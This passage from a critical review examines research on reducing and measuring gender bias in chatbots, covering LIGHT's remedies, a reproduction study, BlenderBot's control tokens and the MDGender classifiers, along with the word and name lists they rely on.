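| Newly invented characters | 151 | 120 | 1,448 | 1,719 |
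| Total | 646 | 608 | 3,602 | 4,856 |

The two added groups in the table total 2,979 characters, 350 more than the 2,629 given in the text, and they include 120 newly invented men who should not be there. The added groups contain exactly 350 male characters, 230 swapped and 120 invented, so 2,629 is the number of female and neutral characters alone. Someone apparently subtracted all the men when writing the text but left them in the table.

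With all the added men, the collection has 646 female and 608 male characters, which fits the claim of approximate balance. Without any of them, the number of male characters falls to 258. If Dinan and colleagues dropped only the newly invented men, as their description implies, 488 men and 2,859 added characters remain. The 120 men in the table can't be all those the workers invented, because three times 151 is about 450. In an earlier version of the text, Dinan and colleagues gave the number of new characters as 2,676, which doesn't match any combination of the added groups in the table.

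Workers then used the new personas to write 507 dialogues containing 6,658 utterances, about 6 per cent of the size of the original corpus. The researchers favoured women when choosing characters, and told the workers to assume social, economic and political equality between the genders. They point out that an invented world need not reproduce medieval inequality.

On its own, this material did little to improve the scores. Male bias fell in three bins but rose from 80 to 86.5 per cent in the fourth. The chatbot used more gendered words than the baseline in every bin, and its F1 fell from 11.42 to 10.44. Dinan and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that each method improved all three scores.

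The scores were also a poor test of whether the new dialogues served their purpose. Dinan and colleagues wanted more female characters, and wanted them to be interesting and independent. If a chatbot learned from these dialogues to write about queens who rule rather than embroider, its word counts and F1 would not necessarily change.

### Labelling the bins

The third remedy uses control tokens. Before training, a program finds the bin of each human reply and adds a matching label to the end of the preceding conversation. The chatbot learns that one label precedes replies with only female words, another precedes replies with no gendered words, and so on. A developer can then choose a label to influence the reply. Dinan and colleagues suggest that a classifier, rather than a word list, could supply the label, an idea they took up in the MDGender paper.

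The last row of the next table is for a chatbot trained with all three remedies.

| Model | Male bias, F0M0 | Male bias, F0M+ | Male bias, F+M0 | Male bias, F+M+ | F1, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | – | 100 | 0 | 50.71 | – |
| Baseline | 88.39 | 90.26 | 77.99 | 80.05 | 11.42 |
| Word swapping | 71.03 | 68.57 | 56.18 | 58.01 | 11.62 |
| New characters and dialogues | 82.44 | 86.43 | 72.1 | 86.5 | 10.44 |
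| Control tokens | 68.75 | 98.08 | 2.69 | 45.86 | 11.38 |
| All three | 64.19 | 97.94 | 7.13 | 50.94 | 11.99 |

The last two models are much closer to the human figures than the others, but in this test they were given the correct label for the human reply in each conversation. A chatbot that uses female words after receiving the label for "female words only" is following an instruction, while the baseline had to infer from the conversation that a woman was the likely subject. The results show that the labels work, but little about whether the chatbot's use of context improved.

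Dinan and colleagues leave some doubt about what counts as success. In the caption to their results, they say that a male bias closer to 50 per cent is better. By that standard, the combined model's scores of 97.94 and 7.13 are worse than the baseline's 90.26 and 77.99. In the text, they praise the combined model for being closest to the human replies, which is a different goal. Matching human replies in every bin would reproduce the corpus's imbalance.

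A developer who wants to change the imbalance has to choose the label without looking at a human reply, so Dinan and colleagues also tested fixed labels. When they used F0M0 (no gendered words) for every conversation, only about one word in 560 was gendered, compared with about one in 36 for the baseline. F1 was 11.61, still slightly above the baseline. The label could also override the context. With the label fixed at F+M0 (female words but no male ones), only 16 per cent of gendered words were male in conversations where people had used only male words. Asking for words of both genders every time lowered F1 to 9.79.

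### Checks that don't count words

These results are somewhat circular. Dinan and colleagues used a word list to create the labels, trained the chatbot to follow them, and then used word lists to judge its replies. A chatbot that has learned to avoid the words on a list will score well on that list. The list omits "hag" and "wench", so the chatbot was not trained to avoid them, and the score would not count them if they appeared.

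Two further tests provide a partial answer. In the first, a classifier trained to recognise offensive language flagged 13.0 per cent of the human replies, 14.25 per cent of the baseline's and 10.37 per cent of the combined model's. The classifier doesn't use the gendered word list, so the improvement is not circular in the same way. But Dinan and colleagues do not give results for each remedy separately, so it is impossible to tell whether the labels, the swapped words or the new dialogues were responsible. Offensive language is also a different problem from gender bias, since an insult may have nothing to do with gender and a polite remark may be full of stereotypes.

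In the second test, crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each of two chatbots, the baseline and the combined model with its label fixed at F0M0. Human judges then compared the conversations in pairs. They found the gender of the combined model's character harder to guess (p < 0.01) and the two chatbots about equally engaging. The test measured engagement because a chatbot could avoid gendered words but become dull, for example by replacing "witch" with "person".

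Asking judges to guess gender measures nearly the same thing as counting gendered words. A judge who reads "I am the king" has an easy clue, and the F0M0 label removes such clues. Dinan and colleagues chose this question because it worked better than asking judges directly about sexism. In the preprint, they explain that crowdworkers often disagreed with them about what was sexist, and that crowdworkers had written the biased personas in the first place. That is a reasonable objection to relying on such judges, but the results therefore have no support from a human evaluation of sexism in the replies.

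The wife's lines about dust and cleaning, from her conversation with the merchant, are an example of what remains untested. A chatbot that produced them would score well on a count of words such as "she" and "husband". A judge guessing her gender might have only the housework as a clue, and the offensiveness classifier would probably not flag the lines.

### The reproduction

Dinan and colleagues' project page provides the data and a way to switch each remedy on or off, but it lists the trained models only as "TBD", so anyone who wants to check the results has to train the chatbots again. Eaton and Naghavi, of the University of Washington, did so for a challenge that invites researchers to reproduce published work. Emily Dinan told them which Reddit-trained model to start from and gave them most of the settings, which the paper had left out. Training each model took between 1.3 and 4.6 hours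 on a single graphics processor.

Dinan et al. set out to test whether control tokens make a chatbot's gendered words match those in the human replies, and whether all three remedies together do the same. Their results supported both claims. They did not set out to test the claim about amplification, but their baseline results are relevant to it.

| Bin | Baseline male bias, original | Baseline male bias, reproduction | Combined male bias, original | Combined male bias, reproduction |
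|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0M0 | 88.39 | 45.14 | 64.19 | 43.53 |
| F0M+ | 90.26 | 52.35 | 97.94 | 97.13 |
| F+M0 | 77.99 | 42.07 | 7.13 | 1.95 |
| F+M+ | 80.05 | 46.28 | 50.94 | 43.01 |

In the two bins with words of only one gender, the combined model followed its labels about as well as the original, slightly less closely in F0M+ and more closely in F+M0. The baseline was very different from the original's. Its male bias in F+M0 was 42 per cent instead of 78, and it used more female words than male ones in three of the four bins. Eaton and Naghavi acknowledge the lower male bias as the main difference between the two sets of results, but conclude that the overall trends are the same and support the original paper. That is fair for the two claims they tested, but the amplification result did not reappear.

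Eaton and Naghavi suggest two causes. The first is that the two studies may have used different word lists. Eaton and Naghavi sorted replies with a list of 1,049 gendered words, and suspect that Dinan and colleagues may have used the 421-word list they released for swapping. The second is that the studies may have stopped training at different points. Eaton and Naghavi stopped once the model no longer improved on a separate set of conversations, and their F1 scores were higher than the original ones (15.56 for the combined model, compared with 11.99). Dinan and colleagues do not report when they stopped training.

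The stopping rule could easily explain the higher F1, but not why most of the gendered words were female. The corpus has three male words for every female one, so learning more from it should not make a chatbot favour female words.

A difference in counting seems more likely, and other figures in the reproduction support this. Eaton and Naghavi's model with control tokens alone closely followed its labels, which came from the human replies, so its own replies should divide between the bins in roughly the same way as the human ones. They report that about 41 per cent of the model's replies had no gendered words, 34 per cent had only female words and 15 per cent had only male words, compared with 61, 8 and 27 per cent of the human replies in the original test set.

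In their reproduction, Eaton and Naghavi apparently found far more female words in LIGHT than Dinan and colleagues had, enough to reverse the imbalance between male and female words. The baseline's rate of gendered words, between 5.5 and 7.7 per cent, was also at least about twice the original rate. A longer word list that included some common words could have caused this, as could a mistake in matching. They did not repeat the count with the shorter list, which would have been the simplest way to check.

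This makes Eaton and Naghavi's baseline hard to use as evidence for or against amplification. They do not report the figure for the human replies. A male bias of 42 per cent would be a reduction if the human replies had 73 per cent by the same count, and an increase if they had 35. Their results do show that the measure is fragile, since two teams with the same corpus and the same kind of chatbot got baseline figures that differ by more than 30 points in every bin.

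Eaton and Naghavi also asked whether the new characters and dialogues were worth collecting. A model trained with only word swapping and control tokens came within about two points of the combined model on every measure, with an overall F1 of 15.31 compared with 15.56. They conclude that the extra data may not justify the time and money. This agrees with the original results, in which the new data had little effect by itself. However, both teams relied on scores that could not detect better female characters.

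As a cheaper substitute, Eaton and Naghavi had a chatbot write replies to the training conversations. When a reply contained no gendered words, or about as many male as female ones, they usually replaced the human reply with it. A new model trained on the resulting conversations performed about as well as the combined one, with a male bias closer to 50 per cent in every bin. They warn that repeating the process could make the conversations less coherent.

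### The neutral label in a larger chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues, again including Emily Dinan, applied the control tokens to BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They trained it with all four labels, then fixed the label at F0M0 in conversation so that it would use as few gendered words as possible. They tested it on conversations from ConvAI2 and Reddit.

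| | Human replies | Without labels | Label fixed at F0M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2: replies with a male word (%) | 8.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| ConvAI2: replies with a female word (%) | 6.2 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Reddit: replies with a male word (%) | 14.2 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| Reddit: replies with a female word (%) | 5.15 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| ConvAI2: offensive replies, by classifier (%) | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Reddit: offensive replies, by classifier (%) | 16.5 | 10.0 | 5.3 |

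The label reduced gendered words by more than half on both sets of conversations but did not balance them. On ConvAI2, replies with male and female words had been almost equally common, but afterwards female words appeared twice as often as male ones. Male bias therefore moved away from 50 per cent even though the chatbot used fewer gendered words, which is a good reason to report both the amount of gendered language and its balance.

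Without labels, the chatbot used fewer gendered words than people did. It amplified the imbalance between male and female words on Reddit, where it gave nearly four replies with a male word for each one with a female word, while people gave fewer than three. On ConvAI2, its replies were closer to balance than the human ones. Whether a chatbot amplifies an imbalance may therefore depend on the conversations as well as on how the chatbot works.

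The F0M0 label also cut offensive replies on Reddit by almost half, as measured by the classifier. With the three other labels, the rate was between 8.6 and 9.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues also tried a more direct method, apparently blocking the chatbot from using any word on a gendered list, and got a rate of 9.4 per cent. So avoiding the listed words does not seem to be enough. Perhaps training with labels steers the chatbot away from whole topics, or towards blander replies.

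Human judges saw no comparable improvement in safety. Xu and colleagues collected 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive, and asked judges whether each model's next reply was acceptable. Judges accepted 55.6 per cent of replies with the F0M0 label and 55.0 per cent without it, a difference of about one reply. Xu and colleagues note that this may be the wrong kind of test for a method aimed at gender bias. Judges split 50 to 50 on which version was more engaging.

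Since the method didn't reduce engagement, they recommend including it anyway, but say that a full evaluation would need other tests. They also note that it covers only explicitly male or female words on a fixed list, and can't account for changes in usage or for people who are neither men nor women.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation*, Lau (2021) repeated the procedure on a version of BlenderBot with 90 million parameters. On ConvAI2, the F0M0 label reduced the share of replies with a female word from 5.25 to 2.10 per cent, and the share with a male word from 7.90 to 1.40 per cent. The same model was nearly as neutral with no label. Most human replies in its training data had no gendered words, so it may have learned to use neutral language by default.

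Lau then added a second set of labels for stereotypes, using StereoSet, a collection of sentences that express a stereotype, contradict one or are unrelated to the subject. With labels for neutral words and an unrelated reply, none of the chatbot's replies to 425 StereoSet examples were gendered or offensive. With labels for neutral words and a stereotype, gendered words remained rare (no more than about 2 per cent of replies had a male one), but 12.94 per cent of replies were offensive. A chatbot can therefore be offensive while using hardly any gendered words. These results are only indirect evidence about gender, however, because most of StereoSet covers other stereotypes, such as those about race or nationality.

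In another experiment, Lau tested for sexism directly by showing chatbots tweets from a collection of hostile sexism and asking whether each was acceptable. A classifier then decided whether the chatbot agreed. It found agreement in 43.75 per cent of replies from the model trained with gender labels and 20.60 per cent of those from the original BlenderBot. The classifier was too unreliable for this to show that controlling gendered words had made the chatbot more sexist. When Lau checked 200 replies from each model by hand, the classifier had classified 70 per cent of those from the model with labels correctly, but only 39 per cent of those from the original. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33 per cent of the time. Lau thinks the classifier did worse on the original BlenderBot because its replies were longer, and so harder to classify than a short yes or no.

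## Classifying who is spoken about, spoken to and speaking

In the MDGender paper, Dinan and colleagues describe problems with word lists before proposing a replacement. Lists don't distinguish people spoken to from people spoken about, so "sir" and "he" each add one to the male count. They also sort everything into male and female, and they omit words that are gendered only through context or habit. For example, "bag" is an insult to a woman in "old bag", and "cup" hints at a man in "wear a cup".

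Dinan et al. replace word counts with classifiers, programs that process a whole sentence and predict a gender for each of three roles: the person spoken about (ABOUT), the person addressed (TO) and the speaker (AS). In "Excuse me, sir, have you seen my husband?", ABOUT is masculine because of "husband" and TO because of "sir". AS is probably feminine, since most people with husbands are women, but a man could say it too. Counting gendered words gives two male words and no female ones, so the sentence scores as 100 per cent male even though the speaker is probably a woman.

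The distinction is useful, for example, to a developer who might want a chatbot with a female character that speaks to and about everybody in the same way. The developer would leave AS unchanged and balance the other two roles.

### Where the labels came from

Dinan and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples from eight existing corpora, using four labels: masculine, feminine, neutral and unknown. "Hello!" is labelled unknown because nobody could tell the speaker's gender from it. The neutral label covers people with a non-binary identity and characters with no gender, such as a magic tree.

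| Corpus | Role | Male | Female | Neutral | Unknown | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | ABOUT | 10M | 1M | 1M | – | Pronouns on the page |
| Funpedia (Wikipedia, reworded) | ABOUT | 19K | 3K | 1K | – | Much the same method |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | ABOUT | 6K | 1K | 1K | – | The biography under discussion |
| Image Chat | ABOUT | 39K | 15K | 154K | – | A program that captions images |
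| Yelp reviews | AS | 1M | 1M | – | – | An earlier gender classifier |
| ConvAI2 | AS and TO | 22K | 22K | – | 86K | Personas |
| OpenSubtitles (films) | AS | 149K | 69K | – | 131K | Characters' names and family words |
| OpenSubtitles (films) | TO | 95K | 45K | – | 209K | Usually the next character to speak |
| LIGHT | AS and TO | 13K | 8K | – | 83K | Workers' labels for the personas |

Hardly any of these labels come from people stating their own gender. For Wikipedia, a program counted "he", "she" and "they" on each page and gave every paragraph its page's label, so a paragraph about a woman's father on her page is labelled feminine. For Yelp, the researchers kept only the reviews that the earlier classifier labelled with high confidence. These reviews presumably sound most typical of men or women, and a new classifier trained on them partly learns to reproduce the earlier one's predictions.

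The TO labels for ConvAI2 have a different problem. The workers who wrote those conversations could not see each other's personas, so a worker's opening line cannot reflect the partner's gender, but it is still labeled with that gender.

The table also has no neutral examples for TO or AS. Even for ABOUT, the words most over-represented on neutral Wikipedia pages include "volcanic", "forested" and "electrified", so those pages seem to be more about islands and railways than about non-binary people. The classifiers therefore go less far beyond male and female than a reader might expect from the objection to word lists.

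### Training on unknown labels

Most corpora have labels for only one or two roles. Wikipedia paragraphs, for example, are labeled for their subject but not their author. Where the ABOUT label was missing, Dinan and colleagues assigned one using a classifier trained on the corpora that had it. These assigned labels can be odd. In the Hugging Face copy of the data, a greeting from someone about to go "cheetah chasing" is labeled ABOUT:male, with a probability of 0.65, although it isn't about anybody except the speaker. The classifier labeled the same greeting neutral when that option was available.

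Where TO or AS was missing, they assigned masculine or feminine at random and kept switching the label between passes through the data. Suppose the model gives a text a probability p of being masculine, and the text carries each label half the time. Its average loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 0.5. The model thus learns to be undecided about such texts, and the researchers can keep them for the roles that do have labels. They also repeated examples from the rarer classes, since more than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia examples were male.

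The classifiers are built on BERT, a language model from 2018. A classifier turns the text x into a list of numbers h(x), and each possible label c, such as "TO:feminine", into another list g(c). The label's score is the dot product h(x) · g(c), the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. Training raises the correct label's score relative to the others. Given "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", the model should rank TO:masculine first among the TO labels and AS:feminine first among the AS labels. Dinan and colleagues trained a single-task model for each role and a multitask model for all three.

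### A test set of rewritten sentences

Because the training labels were noisy, Dinan and colleagues commissioned a separate test set, also called MDGender. Pairs of crowdworkers held conversations, each playing a persona with a stated gender and discussing part of a Wikipedia biography. Other workers then rewrote each line so that most people would guess a particular gender, male or female, for the person spoken about, spoken to or speaking. The rewriters also rated whether someone else would be certain, pretty sure or unsure of that guess. The test set has 2,345 sentences, nearly 800 for each role.

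Some rewrites add information. Adding "and her dog" to the end of "I went for a coffee with my friend" makes it qualify as a line about a woman. In another rewrite, a worker changed "She" to "He" to turn a sentence about a woman who designed a war cemetery into one about a man.

English has fewer words that reveal the speaker's gender, so workers relied on stereotypes about what men and women do. The paper gives the example "I just got back from football practice". More men than women play football, so many readers would guess a man, but the sentence doesn't specify the speaker's gender. A classifier gets such an item right by making the same guess as the worker. It can't give the more careful answer that the gender is unknown, because that is not one of the options. The dataset's accompanying description reports that 67 per cent of the workers were men and 18 per cent were women, so men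 wrote most of the lines meant to sound like a woman.

Two of the printed examples also confuse the roles. One worker had to make a line sound as if a woman were speaking and added "How about you ma'am?", which shows that the listener is a woman. In the illustration of the workers' instructions, the task is to write a line about a man, but the answer, "nice to meet you too, David!", is addressed to a man. Two examples don't show how common such errors are, but the errors matter because the test set is meant to keep the roles apart.

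### How accurate the classifiers are

The table gives the percentage of test sentences each model labelled correctly, averaged over male and female items. A model that always answered "masculine" would score 50.

| Model | ABOUT | TO | AS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ABOUT only | 70.43 | 44.44 | 67.75 | 60.87 |
| Trained on TO only | 50.12 | 49.39 | 50.41 | 49.97 |
| Trained on AS only | 46.97 | 57.27 | 78.21 | 60.82 |
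| Multitask | 62.59 | 78.25 | 72.15 | 67.13 |

Either the multitask average of 67.13 or one of the three figures beside it is wrong, because those figures average 71.0. The averages for the other models are correct. The data description repeats 67.13, so readers are likely to see that figure.

Dinan and colleagues report that the single-task models could not transfer to other roles, and take this as a sign that gender is expressed differently in each. However, the ABOUT model scored 67.75 on AS, almost as high as on its own role. The TO model failed on every role, including its own, because it labelled nearly everything masculine. The multitask model reached 78.25 on TO with the same TO examples plus others, so the TO model's training may have gone wrong. The AS model provides the clearest evidence of a difference between roles, scoring 78 on speakers and below 50 on people spoken about.

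Other work gives some support for treating speaker and listener separately. *Listener's Social Identity Matters in Personalised Response Generation* (2020) sorted conversations by the genders of both people and removed the words most typical of each kind of pair. Removing words typical of conversations between two men didn't affect the classification of conversations between two women, and vice versa. In mixed pairs, which of the two was speaking also made some difference. A speaker's style may therefore depend on the combination of genders, which separate TO and AS labels don't capture.

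The classifiers did much worse on ordinary dialogue than on the rewritten sentences. On held-out parts of the training corpora, the multitask model's accuracy for AS was 55 per cent on ConvAI2, 58 on OpenSubtitles and 59 on LIGHT. For TO it was 54, 57 and 60. Accuracy on Yelp was higher, at 70 per cent, but that figure only measures agreement with another classifier. Wrong labels must account for some of the shortfall, and so must lines such as "Hello!", which contain no clue to gender. On a new dialogue corpus, accuracy will probably be closer to these dialogue figures than to the 72 and 78 per cent on the test set.

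### Hiding the gendered words

Dinan and colleagues tested how much the classifier depends on words such as "she" by retraining it on Wikipedia biographies with those words removed, and then with names removed as well. In these tests it chose between three labels, so random guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| Text available to the classifier | Male | Female | Neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
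| Everything | 88.65 | 88.22 | 68.58 | 81.82 |
| Without gendered words | 86.94 | 74.62 | 74.33 | 78.63 |
| Without gendered words or names | 82.10 | 82.52 | 55.21 | 73.28 |

Without names or the listed gendered words, the classifier was still right 73 per cent of the time. That is 40 percentage points above guessing, compared with 48 points when it had the full text. Biographies therefore contain a lot of information about gender that a count of gendered words would miss.

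However, the 8.5-point drop does not measure how much information the hidden words carried. If a pronoun and a job title both indicate a woman, removing either one barely lowers accuracy, because the other remains. The separate columns are also hard to interpret. Accuracy for women fell by nearly 14 points without gendered words, then rose by 8 when names were also removed. Removing names is unlikely to make women easier to recognise, so the boundary between feminine and neutral probably differed between the retrained classifiers.

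*Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) scores bias in image captions with a similar procedure. Gendered words are replaced with a placeholder, and a classifier predicts the gender from the rest of the caption. The researchers train the classifier ten times from different random starting points and report the average and spread. Dinan and colleagues report only one figure for each condition, so the three-point drop from hiding gendered words could be partly chance.

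The gender cues that remain after masking include any gendered words the list lacked, facts such as a pregnancy, occupations that one gender has dominated, and differences in how writers describe men and women. Most people would call only the last of these biased writing, and the test cannot separate it from the others. The test also covers only ABOUT in encyclopedia text, with no masked version for TO or AS, or for any dialogue corpus.

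### Steering a chatbot by role

Dinan and colleagues tried the multitask classifier on three tasks. For the first, they made a new version of the control tokens from the LIGHT paper, using the classifier to label 250,000 Reddit comments. They trained a separate chatbot for each role, and another with labels from a word list. Each chatbot then wrote 1,000 replies to lines from ConvAI2 under each label.

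| Type of label | Gendered words, feminine label | Per cent male, feminine label | Gendered words, masculine label | Per cent male, masculine label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TO | 246 | 48.0 | 372 | 75.0 |
| AS | 227 | 51.0 | 402 | 71.6 |
| ABOUT | 1,151 | 19.72 | 800 | 91.62 |
| Word list | 1,158 | 18.22 | 1,459 | 94.8 |

The classifier's ABOUT labels worked almost as well as the word list's, by a measure that favours the word list. With the feminine TO and AS labels, the chatbot produced about as many male words as female ones. This may not mean the labels failed. Only a third of the gendered words in women's lines are female in the film subtitles used for training, so a chatbot that imitates those women will often talk about men. The masculine labels still raised the share of male words by more than 20 percentage points, so the labels had some effect.

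Dinan and colleagues reasonably conclude that word lists are not enough to evaluate this kind of control, but their only other evidence is a set of sample replies. With AS:feminine the chatbot wrote "Awwww, that sounds wonderful", and with AS:masculine it wrote "You can do it bro!" These replies sound different, mainly because they follow stereotypes. No readers judged whether the replies seemed to come from, or speak to, a woman.

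One sample shows a more serious problem. When asked whether being vegan means not wanting to be a superhero, the chatbot given the label ABOUT:feminine replied, "She's a girl. She can't be a superhero!!!" By word count, this reply is a complete success because it has three female words and no male ones.

### Biographies and offensive messages

The second task was to find the most gendered biographies on Wikipedia. The classifier gave each paragraph a probability of being about a man, and a page's score was the median of its paragraphs' probabilities. The average score was 0.90 for biographies of men, 0.042 for biographies of women and 0.74 for all 65,000 biographies.

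The overall figure mostly reflects whom Wikipedia covers. If a share m of the biographies are about men, then 0.90m + 0.042(1 − m) = 0.74, which makes m about 81 per cent, close to the male share of the training data. Dinan and colleagues are more interested in the gap between the classifier's average confidence about women (0.958) and about men (0.90), which they say might mean that biographies of women contain more gendered text. The gap might also arise because they balanced the training data by repeating the female examples many times.

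The ten most masculine pages were mostly about conductors, composers and actors. The ten most feminine included several film stars, but also three members of the US Congress and the aviator Jacqueline Cochran, so a high feminine score doesn't require a stereotypically feminine career. The most gendered paragraph about the actress Linda Darnell describes how she interrupted her career because of her husband, which Dinan and colleagues see as a negative stereotype. But a fair biography would include this if it happened, and the words "her" and "husband" would be enough to produce the score.

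For the third task, the classifier labelled messages that people had already sorted into safe and offensive. The figures are the masculine share of the messages it labelled masculine or feminine.

| Role | Safe messages (%) | Offensive messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ABOUT | 81.03 | 70.66 |
| TO | 44.68 | 60.15 |
| AS | 42.29 | 65.12 |

The classifier labelled offensive messages as written by men, addressed to men and about women more often than it did safe messages. All three differences are far larger than chance would produce. But they are differences in the classifier's predictions, and nobody checked who wrote the messages. If men do most of the swearing in film subtitles, the classifier may have learned to associate swearing with men and labelled insults accordingly.

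Dinan and colleagues also looked at the 20 most common words in offensive messages about each gender. Fifteen of the words used about women were gendered terms, swear words or sexual, compared with five of those used about men. Because this count combines gendered terms with swear words, the gap alone doesn't show that the messages about women were cruder.

### What above-chance accuracy can show

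Dinan and colleagues treat the classifiers' success itself as evidence of bias. By their definition, a classifier would do hardly better than chance if text were unbiased. Current classifiers do much better than chance, so they conclude that present-day text is biased.

This doesn't follow from most of their results. People in the ideal world would still write "she" and "her", and a classifier could use those words to do very well on ABOUT. Above-chance accuracy is evidence of bias, in the paper's sense, only after the explicit words are removed. The masking test therefore supports the argument, but the scores on the MDGender test set don't, since workers wrote that set specifically to make gender obvious.

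Even when the text is masked, the conclusion depends on the paper's broad definition of bias. Accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier relied on facts, such as a pregnancy, or on writers' habit of mentioning women's looks.

Researchers still make the same inference. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) defines a language model as biased if gender is easier to extract from its internal representations than from those of an untrained model with the same design. Its rationale is that a model that encodes gender could use it, for example when predicting a person's occupation from a biography. This concern is reasonable, but a model needs the same information to choose between "he" and "she". To show misuse, a researcher would have to change the gender in a biography and see whether the predicted occupation changed.

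*Who Gets the Mic?* (2025) studies the voices that a speech program called Bark assigns to written text. It treats consistently choosing a female voice for "fussy" and "prissy" as a bias, but notes that a female voice for "housewife" may reflect only the word's meaning. Dinan and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, give both kinds of word the same label.

### Later uses of the classifiers

Dinan and colleagues released the multitask classifier, but their project page still lists the OpenSubtitles data as "coming soon", so nobody can retrain the classifier from the released files alone. Xu and colleagues mentioned the new approach in their BlenderBot work but used word lists and left the new approach for future work.

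In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) had BlenderBot talk to a copy of itself, with one copy introducing itself by a man's or a woman's name. They used the classifier to guess the name's gender from the later lines, and measured bias as its percentage accuracy minus the 50 expected by chance. Their design avoids the main weakness of the original argument because they chose the name at random. The two sets of conversations had no prior differences for the classifier to detect, so anything it picked up must have come from the chatbot's response to the name. That could still be something harmless, such as repeating the name.

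The largest BlenderBot scored 1.40, meaning the classifier was right 51.4 per cent of the time. When the speaker used a gendered noun such as "woman" instead of a name, the score was still only 2.92. Either the conversations contained few clues about gender, or the classifier missed many of the clues. The second explanation is quite plausible given the classifier's results on ordinary dialogue, so the scores are more useful for comparing chatbots than for judging how biased any one of them is.

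Smith and Williams also used the classifier's labels to steer the chatbot towards neutral replies. The classifier-based score improved, falling to 0.89, compared with 1.10 for a chatbot with similar training and no labels. But a direct comparison of word frequencies showed that the gap between conversations with men's and women's names roughly doubled.

The test sentences have also been used as training data. Horych, Wessel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, included MDGender among 59 tasks used to train a detector of media bias, and grouped gender classification with sexism detection as "gender bias" tasks. But many MDGender sentences are unbiased, like a greeting to someone called David. Because their labels record gender, a detector that treats them as examples of bias may learn to react to any mention of gender.

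### Separating fact from stereotype

*DiFair* (2023) tests language models' knowledge of factual gender separately from their gender bias. It contains sentences that specify a person's gender, where a good model should choose the right gender, and sentences that don't, where it should show no preference. Methods for reducing bias improved fairness on this test but also damaged the models' knowledge of factual gender.

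Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, looked for the reason inside two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They gave the models sentences to complete, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of "sister", and "The nurse is nice, isn't", where it follows from a stereotype. They searched for circuits, the smallest sets of internal connections that reproduce at least 80 per cent of a model's behaviour on a task. In Llama, the circuit they found with stereotyped sentences fully reproduced the model's performance on sentences where a pronoun had already stated the gender.

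In a second experiment, they switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to Llama's stereotyped answers. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68 to 47 per cent. On factual sentences, the probability of the right answer also fell, from 91 to 80 per cent, and the model preferred the wrong gender or a neutral word in about one case in ten, which it had never done before. Fact and stereotype overlap in these models but are not identical, since the stereotyped answers lost nearly twice as much probability. A test of stereotypes alone would have missed the decline on factual sentences.

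Veloso and Schütze did not test Dinan and colleagues' classifiers, which are older and do a different job. Their results still suggest that a test of gender bias needs separate items for fact and stereotype from the start. Dinan and colleagues meant the confidence ratings in the MDGender test set to make a similar distinction, between facts and statistical tendencies, but the ratings are unreliable. One worker was "certain" that readers would take an NFL player for a man, which is reasonable, but another was only "pretty sure" that they would take someone called Tina for a woman. Dinan and colleagues don't report accuracy by rating, so it isn't known whether their classifiers did better on statements of gender or on stereotypes.

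## Counting marked words and first names in assistant and film-recommendation data

Three years after Dinan and colleagues called word lists insufficient, Seaborn and colleagues used the two lists released with the MDGender paper to look for the masculine default in MASSIVE and ReDial, two corpora for training voice assistants and other conversational programs. They expected to find a surplus of masculine pronouns, gender-marked words and names.

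### Commands to a device and conversations about films

Amazon released MASSIVE in April 2022. It contains over a million requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages, and Seaborn and colleagues used the US English part, which has 113,979 words. The requests derive from an earlier project in which crowdworkers made up commands for a household robot from about 200 prompts, so many are variations on the same few tasks. The published examples include "how do you subtract numbers" and "what time are the hockey games tonight", all in lower case.

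ReDial dates from 2018 and is twelve times as large, with 1,371,903 words in 11,348 dialogues. Pairs of crowdworkers recommended films to each other and talked about what they liked. Film titles appear in the corpus as numbers, as in "I saw @119144 last night and really liked it!" This keeps titles out of the count of gendered words, which is useful because a worker who recommends *The Godfather* has not really chosen to use a masculine word.

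Users of an assistant ask it to call or email somebody, often a relative, while the people mentioned in ReDial are mostly characters, actors and directors. Because the subjects differ so much, a gap in bias between the two corpora may have nothing to do with their age, though Seaborn and colleagues thought the newer one might be less biased.

### Where the lists came from

Seaborn and colleagues write that crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about two thirds of them men, judged the gender of the 409 words. They attribute the 22,609 names to US census data from 1879 to 2019. Neither account matches the files that Dinan and colleagues released.

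The names come in 139 files, called yob1880 to yob2018. The Social Security Administration's *National Data on the relative frequency of given names*, a note that accompanies the agency's data, describes the same arrangement: one file for each year of birth after 1879, with a name, a sex and a number on every line. One line records 7,065 girls called Mary. The program that loads the files from Dinan and colleagues reads those three items in the same order. The names therefore almost certainly come from applications for Social Security cards, not from the census. The dates 1879 and 2019 may be a misreading of "after 1879" and of the loading program, whose range is written as ending in 2019 but stops at 2018.

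The Social Security Administration warns in *Background information for popular names* that it doesn't edit the names. Some are recorded with the wrong sex, and entries such as "Baby" and "Unknown" remain in the list. The data is also incomplete for births before 1937, because a large number of those people went through life without requesting a card. The agency also leaves out any name with fewer than five occurrences in a year.

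The total of 22,609 is also puzzling. Dinan and colleagues' dataset card lists the number of lines in each file, and every file from 1989 onwards has more than 22,609. A name given to both boys and girls takes up two lines, but most names take up only one. So Seaborn and colleagues probably used only some of the names, without explaining how they chose them.

Dinan and colleagues write in the MDGender paper that they used existing lists of gendered words. The figure on their card for men among the crowdworkers (67.38 per cent) describes the people who produced the MDGender test sentences. The card is easy to misread because it calls both these sentences and the whole collection "this dataset".

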